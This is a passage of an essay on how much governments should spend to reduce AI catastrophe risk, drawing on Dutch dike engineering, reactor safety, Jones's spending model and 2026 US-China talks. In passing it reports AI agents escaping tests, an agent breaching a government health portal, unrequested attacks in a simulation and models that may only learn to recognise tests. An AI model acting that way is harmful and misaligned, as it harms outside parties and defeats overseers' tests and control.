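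One proposal would have a group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters repeatedly estimate their likelihood and cost. Part of this already happens in American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner and the wind speed, and the insurers could answer because they knew which buildings and workers they covered. Such detail should improve estimates of damage more than estimates of likelihood, because an underwriter who has never seen an AI catastrophe has no more experience to draw on than other forecasters do.

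Reactor engineers' lists of what could go wrong were incomplete too. In March 1975, a few months before the Reactor Safety Study appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry station in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and accidentally set fire to cables that served several safety systems. Fires later became a standard part of reactor risk assessments. Before Fukushima, most assessments covered one reactor at a time, although many stations have several that share a coastline and a power supply.

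### How far the difference is one of degree

The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD organised a meeting at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed risk thresholds with AI companies and regulators. As an example of the older industries' precision, the organisers' account cites the American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a figure it takes from Koessler and colleagues. Some participants warned against expecting similar figures for AI, because the systems are new and keep changing, there are few data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can do harm in too many ways to assess. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

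The history of reactor safety supports that reply. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of what a major reactor accident could do. Its experts thought nobody could calculate the probability, and those who guessed gave figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per year for each large reactor, a ten-thousandfold range that is wider than the one Freitas-Groff found for AI. Ten years later, well before the Reactor Safety Study, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a numerical limit on the frequency of radioactive releases. So regulators can discuss a threshold for AI before anybody can measure the risk.

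That doesn't mean they can enforce one. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, after thousands of reactor-years of operation and two severe accidents, and even then refused to use them as licensing standards. In the meantime it relied on detailed engineering rules, which it could write because engineers understood how a reactor works. The reply at the Summit also doesn't address the participants' last warning. Reactors were new in 1957, but people knew what they were for and that the main danger was the escape of radioactive material.

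For the rarest events, the older hazards and AI differ mostly in degree. The 1-in-1,000,000 figures for floods, dams and reactors depend on extrapolation and judgement, and cannot be confirmed within anyone's lifetime. The difference is much greater for smaller, more common events. Hydrologists can compare their curve with the 10-year and 50-year surges, and reactor engineers can count failed pumps, so a bad estimate has some chance of being caught. AI forecasters have almost no comparable data on events between the incidents of 2026 and the catastrophes they are trying to predict. Some of that gap could close within a few years if developers reported incidents along with the number of runs, and if institutes tested more of the steps in between.

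The tolerance transfer requires estimates good enough to show whether the risk is above a limit. The tournament experts' 3 per cent, spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, is about 1 in 2,600 per year, nearly 40 times the Dutch limit on a person's risk of dying in a flood. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is five times the Dutch limit but only half of Reclamation's threshold of 1 in 10,000 for the failure of a dam. An estimate for a Dutch dike can be off by a factor of 15, even with well-understood physics and a century of measurements. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' figure therefore can't be confident that the risk exceeds even the Dutch limit, because a factor of five is too small a margin for an opinion about AI.

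## What to pay when neither the risk nor the effect of spending is known

A government that can't tell whether the risk from AI exceeds a limit still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, without knowing how large the risk is or how far a given sum would lower it. If nobody can rule out a high risk, the government has a reason to spend more, but it also has a reason to spend less if nobody can show that the spending works.

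### Averaging rival estimates

Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent, another puts it at 1 in a million, and an official finds them equally credible. The value of protection depends on the expected loss, so the official needs the average of the two estimates:

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

The average is about 1 per cent, which is half the higher estimate and 10,000 times the lower one. It would hardly change if the second group said 1 in a billion instead, so a sceptic who wants a lower average has to argue that the 2 per cent deserves less weight. To get the average below 1 in 10,000, the official would have to give the 2 per cent a weight of less than 1 in 200.

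If exactly one group is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected number of deaths should be calculated from the plain average of the two estimates. Some forecasters instead use the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product, which here is about 1 in 7,000. That may be a fair summary of what a divided group believes.

The same arithmetic applies to floods. In the earlier example of an imaginary port, the sea rises above 3.7 metres once in 700, 10,000 or 100 billion years, depending on which of the three surge curves is right. If the engineers give the curves equal weight, the yearly probability is about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the worst curve. Dutch engineers also include uncertainty about the soil and the structure when they calculate a dike's flooding probability, so a better survey can lower that probability without any change to the dike.

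### Dislike of unknown probabilities

Many people also dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty about probabilities. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, most would rather draw from a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second bag. An official who shares this dislike might pay more than the average would justify to avoid a danger with unknown odds.

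Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, worked out how this affects the price of safety. Aversion to ambiguity raises the value of a statistical life if an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are alive than when they are dead. An ambiguity-averse person behaves as if the risk of dying were higher than it is. People at higher risk pay more for safety because they are more likely to be dead anyway, in which case the money they saved would do them little good. If money is worth nothing to the dead, the value of a statistical life is

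u(w) / [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

Here p is the risk of dying, u(w) is the benefit of being alive with wealth w, and u′(w) is the benefit of one more dollar. Someone who treats a 1 per cent risk as if it were 2 per cent divides by 0.98 instead of 0.99, so a value of 10 million dollars rises to about 10.1 million. Treich's numerical example also produced an effect too small to justify the large premium for ambiguity that environmental policy seems to contain.

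Even this small effect isn't certain. According to *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), the usual explanation for the effect assumes that people can't buy life insurance or annuities. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey, in *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, found that aversion to ambiguity alone doesn't guarantee that the value of a statistical life rises when people perceive more ambiguity.

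Treich's result applies to a measure that cuts the risk by the same amount whichever estimate is right. A measure that removes a fixed share of the risk, such as a tenth, does far more good if the 2 per cent estimate is right, so an ambiguity-averse official would value it more highly. But even an official who planned for the full 2 per cent would pay only twice as much as one who used the average, so averaging the estimates accounts for most of the rise in the budget.

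Ambiguity can also be a reason to spend less, because the effect of a safety measure may be as uncertain as the danger. In *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), an earlier version of his paper, Treich concluded that the overall effect of ambiguity aversion on people's efforts to protect themselves is unclear. An official who dislikes unknown odds may prefer raising a dike to funding an AI safety programme that might achieve nothing.

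### The dismal theorem

In some cases, the worst possibilities add so much to the expected loss that it is infinite. Suppose a loss of 1 trillion dollars has a probability of 1 in 10, and each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely. The first loss adds 0.1 trillion dollars to the expected loss, a loss of 10 trillion adds 0.2 trillion, a loss of 100 trillion adds 0.4 trillion, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail.

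Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance can produce fat tails. Scientists with limited data don't know how widely outcomes vary, and averaging over the possibilities gives extreme outcomes a higher probability than their best single estimate would. More data helps, but he found that the tail stays fat. His "dismal theorem" states that if prior knowledge doesn't bound the damage tightly enough, the expected loss can become indefinitely large, and cost-benefit analysis no longer gives an answer.

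The economist William Nordhaus (2010) disagreed about how often this happens, pointing out that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. If the harm has a maximum, or if worse outcomes become rare fast enough, the average is finite. Weitzman had already answered an earlier round of criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). By 2011, he described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics.

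Nordhaus's conditions matter a great deal for AI. The harm has a maximum if we count only people alive today. At 10 million dollars each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth 3.3 quadrillion dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 33 trillion. That is slightly more than the country produces in a year, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle it. The harm has no maximum if we also count everyone who might live in the future, so it matters that Shulman and Thornley left those people out.

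A critic quoted in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* objects on more practical grounds that scientists understand the dangers of biology and technology even less well than those of the climate, so anyone who accepts the theorem would have to apply it to many threats at once and would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

Plain averaging has the same weakness. Suppose somebody claims, without evidence, that a new particle accelerator has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. An official who gives the claim a weight of only 1 in 1,000 still ends up with a risk of 1 in 10,000, and removing that risk would be worth 330 billion dollars to Americans. People can easily invent more such claims than any government could afford to act on.

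The best defence is to make the weight depend on the evidence, so that a claim with no support gets a weight of perhaps one in a billion. But supporters of AI spending then have to justify the weight they give to the high estimates with evidence, and can't just say that nobody has disproved them. They have more evidence than the person who fears the accelerator, since many researchers in the field share their concern and AI agents have already broken out of tests. They also have to show that the money would reduce the risk, which they can't do by averaging the estimates.

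### What a higher dike buys

Dutch dike engineers measure the effect of their work with a number called the decimation height. *Toets- en Rekenpeilen Kust en Estuaria ten behoeve van de HR 2011* (Dillingh and de Lima Rego, 2010) defines it as the difference between the water level used to test a sea defence and the level that the sea exceeds one-tenth as often. At Hoek van Holland, for a norm of 1 in 10,000 per year, it is 81 centimetres, because the sea reaches about 5.05 metres above the Dutch reference level once in 10,000 years and about 5.86 metres once in 100,000 years. It is 55 centimetres at Vlissingen in the south-west and 27 centimetres at West-Terschelling, on one of the northern islands.

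If D is the decimation height, raising the dike by h changes the yearly probability that the water comes over the top roughly as follows:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−h/D)

At Hoek van Holland, raising a dike by half a metre would make the sea about a quarter as likely to reach the dike's crest. The formula covers only still water. Waves can throw water over a dike before the sea reaches the crest, so Rijkswaterstaat's *Toepasbaarheidstoets CR2011* uses a separate decimation height for waves.

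Engineers have used the decimation height to convert a stricter safety norm into centimetres. Under the rules that Dillingh and de Lima Rego describe, dunes had to meet a norm ten times stricter than dikes did, so engineers tested them against a level two-thirds of a decimation height higher, or 54 centimetres at Hoek van Holland. They left out the other third because the dune calculations already allowed for uncertainties other than the water level.

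An engineer who knows the decimation height can also work out when to stop raising a dike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood would do 50 billion dollars of damage and that raising the dike by the decimation height, 81 centimetres, costs 500 million. This lowers the yearly probability of a flood from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which reduces expected damage by 45 million dollars a year, or 4.5 billion over a century, ignoring discounting. Raising it another 81 centimetres costs about as much but reduces expected damage by only 450 million over a century, so it isn't worth doing.

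The decimation height comes from the same extrapolated curve as the flood probabilities, so it is uncertain too. At the imaginary port, it ranges from about 20 centimetres to 1.6 metres, depending on which of the three curves is right. The Delta Commission, which proposed the old norm of 1 in 10,000, also faced large uncertainties in its cost-benefit analysis. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, it chose that norm partly by assuming that dikes would have some strength to spare. But a higher dike keeps out more water on all three curves, so the engineers at least know that their spending reduces the risk.

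Nobody has measured a similar curve for AI safety, and it might not slope downwards. A research programme can fail, or it can make powerful systems more reliable and so encourage companies to deploy them sooner, which might raise the risk.

The effect of the spending may also depend on which estimate of the risk is right. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be easy to control, with a risk of 1 in a million, or hard to control, with a risk of 2 per cent. A programme halves the risk in the easy case and has no effect in the hard one. Multiplying the average risk of 1 per cent by the average effect of one quarter gives a cut of 0.25 percentage points. But the programme only works in the easy case, which has a one-half chance of being true, and there it cuts the risk by half of 1 in a million. The true expected cut is therefore 1 in 4 million, which is 10,000 times smaller. The first calculation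 is wrong because almost all of the average risk comes from the hard case, where the programme does nothing.

### Jones's spending model

Jones (2025) makes the most explicit attempt to handle both unknowns together in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a chapter in a book on the economics of transformative AI. In other work, he has modelled whether the growth that AI might bring justifies a risk of extinction. Here he takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

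Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. The United States in effect gave up 4 per cent of GDP, through lost economic activity, to limit deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so similar spending might be justified. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. In an earlier model, he and two colleagues found that society would give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

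Another weakness of the comparison is that Covid-19 is better evidence of what people will sacrifice during a disaster than of what they will pay beforehand to make one less likely. People stayed at home when the virus was already spreading and they could see how to avoid it, but their countries had spent little on preparing for a pandemic.

Jones's model describes a person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The person should keep adding to safety until the last dollar gives up as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. Rearranging that condition gives

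s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk.
- η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.
- δ is the risk that remains at that level of spending.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, divided by one year's consumption.

A life worth 10 million dollars and yearly consumption of 56,000 dollars make V about 180. Jones sets δ at 1 per cent and η at 0.01, so that 1 per cent more spending would lower the risk by a hundredth of 1 per cent of its size. He considers all three inputs conservative, and they give

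0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

The person should therefore spend about 1.8 per cent of income on safety. This share is proportional to η, and Jones describes the value used for η only as plausible. If η were 0.001, the share would be 0.18 per cent.

The shortcut treats η and δ as fixed, although both change as spending rises. For the full model, which he set out in a working paper of March 2025, Jones had to assume a complete curve. In terms of total spending, it is

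remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. Total spending is n years' worth of GDP, and each year's worth removes a share ξ of the remaining removable risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and arrives after ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025.

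This curve relates spending to risk, as the decimation height relates dike height to flood risk. In Jones's baseline, making the removable part of the risk ten times smaller takes about 3.3 years' worth of GDP. But the decimation height of 81 centimetres at Hoek van Holland comes from a curve fitted to tide measurements, while Jones assumed the value of ξ.

The model's best budget for the baseline is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or nearly 5 trillion dollars a year for the United States today. Jones then changed one input at a time:

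| Change from the baseline | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5 | 0.57 |
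| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The budget falls when spending is less effective, because the money buys less safety. It also falls when spending is much more effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the reduction in risk. A large budget therefore doesn't show that the spending works well.

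The best budget can also be zero. In the model, this happens roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the number of years before the risk arrives and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6 and the left-hand side is 3. If either ξ or φ were a fifth as large, the left-hand side would be 0.6 and the best budget zero. An initial risk of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would also bring the budget to zero.

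Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs. When he raised the maximum initial risk from 2 to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent and the best budget was zero in about an eighth of the runs. However, the average of these budgets isn't itself the best budget, because a government has to choose one sum without knowing which of the 10 million cases it is in.

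The yearly percentages also look far too high given the value Jones places on a life. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the baseline, spending all of it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The problem seems to be the units, because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of forgone consumption as one. Correcting this would reduce the best budget to zero in the baseline and in almost every variation in the table. If the initial risk were 3 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the first dollar would buy about $1.20 worth of safety, so some spending would be worthwhile.

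The 1.8 per cent is easier to defend as a single payment than as a yearly one. A single payment would be 1,000 dollars per American, or 330 billion dollars in total. Spread over ten years, that is 33 billion a year, more than 300 times the existing spending on catastrophic AI risk, which Shulman and Thornley put at under 100 million.

In the August slides, Jones said that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about 100 billion dollars a year, was straightforward to justify. A decade of that would cost about a trillion dollars, or 3,000 dollars per American, and would be worth it if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. His baseline curve implies only about a third of that reduction. His claim therefore holds only if the first trillion dollars would do about three times as much good as he assumed, which is quite possible for a field with so little money now. Jones told Gilson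 (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, only that it was far larger than current spending.

### Evidence that safety measures work

The survey by Saeri and colleagues offers some evidence on effectiveness, because the experts estimated each risk with and without pragmatic mitigations. With mitigations, their estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5 per cent but stayed above 10 per cent, a cut of at most slightly more than half. Their estimate for harm from companies and states racing each other fell from 16.6 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent, a cut of 40 to 70 per cent.

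If these large cuts were right, even an expensive programme could be worth its cost. But the survey didn't put a price on the mitigations, so we can't work out how much each dollar would reduce the risk. The experts were also estimating the effect of measures nobody had yet carried out. Research on controlling AI systems would do little about two of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment.

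Experiments can measure an effect directly, but only on one kind of failure at a time. Suppose OpenAI's developers retrained their newest model and cut its rate of unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation from 29.2 to 2.9 per cent. They would have good evidence that the retraining had made this failure ten times rarer in the test. To get from there to the risk of catastrophe, they would also need to know how many of the paths to catastrophe begin with such a failure. If one path in ten does, the total risk falls by

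0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent

If one in a thousand does, it falls by 0.09 per cent. Nobody has measured that share. The 9 per cent figure also holds only if the retrained model behaves the same way outside the test as inside it. If the model has only learned to recognise the test, the real cut could be close to zero.

A repair can be worth paying for even without this calculation. An AI agent that attacks outside companies does damage even if it never leads to a catastrophe, and its developers can compare the cost of the repair with that of the damage. That comparison would justify some of the spending on AI safety, but not spending that is worthwhile only if it helps prevent extinction.

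### Paying to find out first

When a measure is expensive and its effect is unknown, it may be better to pay for research before paying for the measure. Suppose a programme costs 300 billion dollars. It has a 20 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth 1 trillion dollars and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected benefit is 200 billion, so a government that has to decide now should reject the programme.

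Now suppose a study could show in advance whether the programme works. The government would buy the programme only if the answer was yes, so its expected gain would be

0.2 × (1,000 − 300) = 140 billion dollars

The government should be willing to pay up to that much for the study, even though it wouldn't buy the programme without it. Economists call this amount the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding with the information minus the expected gain without it. If the programme had a 50 per cent chance of working, the government would buy it even without a study, for an expected gain of 200 billion. With a study, the government would have a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a useless purchase, which would raise the expected gain to 350 billion and make the study worth 150 billion.

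Real studies can be wrong. If the study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the chance that the programme works from 20 to 50 per cent. That is enough to justify buying the programme, and the study is worth 64 billion. If the study is right only 60 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the chance to just 27 per cent. The government would then turn the programme down whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing, because research has value here only if some possible result would change the decision.

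This is a reason to be selective about which AI research to fund. Another survey of experts would probably change few budgets, since months of debate hardly moved the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Learning whether the sceptics' figure should be 1 in a million or 1 in a billion would also be of little use. A government would learn more from studies that test whether the high estimates are right and whether safety measures that work on today's models keep working as models become more capable. The Dutch paid for similar research when they simulated thousands of years of storms, which cost far less than raising the dikes along a whole coast.

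Waiting for results can make the programme less useful. Reason objected to Weitzman's argument partly because people would notice rapid warming and could change course. An AI catastrophe might give less warning. If waiting for the study reduced the programme's possible benefit from 1 trillion to 800 billion dollars, a fully reliable study would be worth 100 billion instead of 140 billion. If the danger arrived before the results, the study would be worth nothing. A government that thinks the danger may be close should therefore start the cheaper and more promising measures now and build the tests into them.

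## Local protection and global harm

The calculations so far assume that a government pays for its own citizens' safety and can buy that safety by itself. This is close to the truth for a dike but not for protection against AI catastrophe, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and a developer abroad may cancel that benefit out.

### Why the Dutch pay for dikes

The Netherlands has 21 water boards, regional authorities that maintain dikes and control water levels. The oldest date from the thirteenth century. The boards levy their own taxes, and residents elect most of their governing members. When a primary dike needs strengthening, the national government normally pays 50 per cent of the cost, the board that manages the dike pays 10 per cent, and all the boards together pay 40 per cent. People in the hilly south-east therefore contribute to sea defences far from their homes.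 But they vote for the parliament that sets the norms, and they would be much poorer if Rotterdam flooded.

The boards need taxes because a dike is a public good. It protects everyone behind it, including people who refuse to contribute, and protecting one house doesn't leave the neighbours with less protection. If payment were voluntary, many homeowners would leave it to others and the dike would be too low. A government can solve this inside its own borders by making everybody pay.

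In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare safe AI development to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. These are global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to pay for them. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies and countries may spend too little on AI safety because each can benefit from the others' spending for free. Nobody can tax the whole world to make up the shortfall.

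How much protection a country will buy against a global catastrophe depends on its population. By a cautious estimate, the $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley propose is worth $646 billion to Americans alone. The same cut in risk is worth only about $35 billion to the 18 million people of the Netherlands, if we value their lives at the same rate. The Dutch government would not buy the package by itself, and if the United States buys it, the Dutch get the $35 billion benefit without paying.

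More measures can be worth buying if countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley's trillion-dollar measure, which cuts the risk by the same amount, was too expensive for the United States alone. Japan and Germany together have about 207 million inhabitants, so the three countries would gain a total of about 1.05 trillion dollars from it. None of them should buy it alone, but all three would be slightly better off if they split the cost by population.

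### Total effort or the weakest dike

In that example it makes no difference which country supplies the money. Economists speak of total effort when every contribution adds equally to the result, as when countries cut greenhouse gas emissions. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a different case, a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along his own stretch of coast. If nine citizens build to 3 metres and the tenth builds to 1 metre, the sea comes in over the low stretch and the extra 2 metres on the other nine stretches are wasted.

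The islanders have less reason to free-ride than people whose contributions add up. Once nine of them have built to 3 metres, the tenth islander's dike determines how well the whole island is protected, including his own house, so he gains by building as high as the rest. The main obstacle is doubt, since nobody wants to pay for 3 metres if a neighbour might stop at 1. A right to inspect each other's dikes would therefore help the islanders more than a compulsory tax to fund them.

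If the tenth citizen is too poor to build, the others should pay for his dike before they raise their own. Rich countries did something similar with smallpox, which could return to any country as long as it survived anywhere. The final eradication campaign cost about 300 million dollars, of which international donors paid roughly a third. After it succeeded, every country could stop vaccinating.

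*State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a primer on AI and collective action, which says that how hard it is to cooperate depends partly on whether one actor or several determine the outcome. In AI safety, this varies by activity. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to control powerful systems, every developer can use it, so the best single effort may be enough. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint Safety Project for such research, which would publish its safety findings and license its commercially valuable inventions to member states. However, Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes systems more capable, so a government may not want its rivals to read it.

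Preventing a catastrophe looks more like the island. Suppose that any of several developers could cause a global catastrophe, and that developer i does so in a given year with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If four careful developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance, the total risk is about 1.04 per cent. If the four careful developers eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 1 per cent. If the careless one instead cut its risk to 1 in 1,000, the total would fall to 0.14 per cent. A government that wants the largest reduction for its money should therefore spend it on reducing the least careful developer's risk, but that developer may be outside its jurisdiction.

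Some defences work regardless of who built the dangerous system. A country can stockpile vaccines or make its hospitals and power grid harder to hack, and its own population gets much of the benefit, as with a dike. This strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for spending on society's defences, because such spending protects a country even if other governments do nothing. The spending would help less against a system that had escaped human control and could find a way around any one country's defences.

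### What a large country can do alone

The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors who gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever others do. If Shulman and Thornley are right, the United States would gain enough from their package to be in this position. Americans should then pay for it for their own sake despite the free-rider problem, even though the Dutch would benefit too.

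American spending on protection works as long as it lowers the total risk. Suppose the yearly risk of AI catastrophe is 1 per cent, half of it from American systems and half from Chinese ones. An American programme that halves the American part brings the total down to 0.75 per cent. But if the programme slows American companies, and Chinese developers skip safety tests to overtake them, the Chinese part could rise from 0.5 to 0.75 per cent. The total would then be back at 1 per cent, and the Americans would have paid for no reduction in risk. Blomquist and colleagues also say that great powers acting without coordination may intensify the race and lose some of the benefit of their own efforts.

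Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that competing countries and companies may cut corners. They add that, other things equal, the developers most likely to deploy a dangerous system are those who most underestimate the danger. Having many developers is therefore risky even if all of them mean well. If ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one deploys such a system is about 65 per cent.

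ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines in unusual detail how a rival would respond. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models, buy older training data cheaply and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk puts them six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months without this help. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to learn from during that time, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

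If this is right, a rival is less able to undo American restraint than many people assume, and the United States has a stronger reason to pay for caution on its own. The estimates are rough, however, and the argument is about who leads. A Chinese system that reaches a dangerous level of capability six months later is still dangerous, unless somebody has used the six months to find a safeguard and persuaded its developer to adopt it. American companies are also trying to stop others from training on their models' outputs, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that it has cut the data such rivals collect by 90 to 99 per cent. To the extent that these efforts work, a slowdown in America would slow China less.

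A large country can also put pressure on others. According to an essay that the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian, American pressure and security guarantees did more than international institutions to end the nuclear weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The essay also argues that nuclear material is far easier for inspectors to track than the components of AI, so a government trying to repeat even this partial success with AI would find it harder to tell who was complying.

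### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In 2026, several prominent people called for a coordinated AI slowdown or a treaty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should coordinate on the pace of progress and governments should cooperate worldwide. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column that ran under this title in The Irish Times, proposed a disarmament treaty between the United States and China, though its writer expected attempts at regulation to fail. The column cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who thinks Washington leaves its companies unregulated largely because of the race with China. On that view, the United States needs an agreement with Beijing before it can have effective rules at home.

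The two governments have agreed to much less. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly identical. Neither text limits what AI systems anyone may build.

An incident channel could still be useful, because AI systems have already caused trouble across borders. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and China would each first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the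 September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November supports his view so far. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that his country would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks the same day, but mentions no limit that Beijing offered to accept. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting advanced chips from abroad, over Chinese objections.

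The most specific result of the talks was an understanding that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on television. None of the written statements from the talks include it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

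On Hirshleifer's island, these two neighbours have agreed to telephone each other if the water comes in, but neither has promised to build its dike to a certain height or let the other measure it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of the academic literature, found that papers on AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety, but disagree, mainly about whether cooperation can be made credible and enforceable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that it can. A country can sign an agreement and secretly carry on as before, and a new government can drop its predecessor's rules, as happened with a 2023 US order that required companies to share safety details with the government.

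This uncertainty should affect what a government buys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown would cost the United States 300 billion dollars and bring benefits worth 500 billion if China also slowed down, but only 100 billion if it didn't. The slowdown is worthwhile only if the chance that China follows is above one half. At a chance of 30 per cent, the expected benefit is 220 billion, so the United States should refuse. But if it could make its slowdown conditional on China's, and verify that China complied, it would pay the 300 billion only when it stood to gain a net 200 billion. Its expected gain would be 0.3 × 200, or 60 billion dollars, which is the most it should spend on the inspectors, chip tracking and negotiations needed for such a deal. At present, then, it makes more sense to pay for verification and for defences that work without China's help than for a costly slowdown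 whose benefits depend on China slowing down too.

### When no outside region can help

Even if every country paid its share, a global catastrophe would differ from a flood in how people can bear the loss. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn at once. Suppose 10,000 owners each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a house worth 200,000 dollars in a given year. About ten houses will burn in a typical year, and rarely more than twenty. If each owner pays 400 dollars a year into a shared fund, the fund can cover twenty houses, which is enough to meet its claims nearly every year.

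If the same 10,000 houses stand behind one dike that fails once in 1,000 years, the expected loss is the same. But in the year of the flood, the fund needs 2 billion dollars and has collected only 4 million. The fund can survive only by sharing the risk with people elsewhere. For this reason, Dutch home insurance generally excludes flooding from a failed primary dike. The victims would depend on the national government, which can tax the parts of the country that stayed dry. After the flood of 1953, help also came from abroad.

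When a catastrophe hits every country at once, none is left unharmed to help the others. Covid-19 was a mild example. Many governments restricted exports of medical supplies because their own hospitals needed them. After a much worse catastrophe, there might be nobody able to send food or rebuild a power grid.

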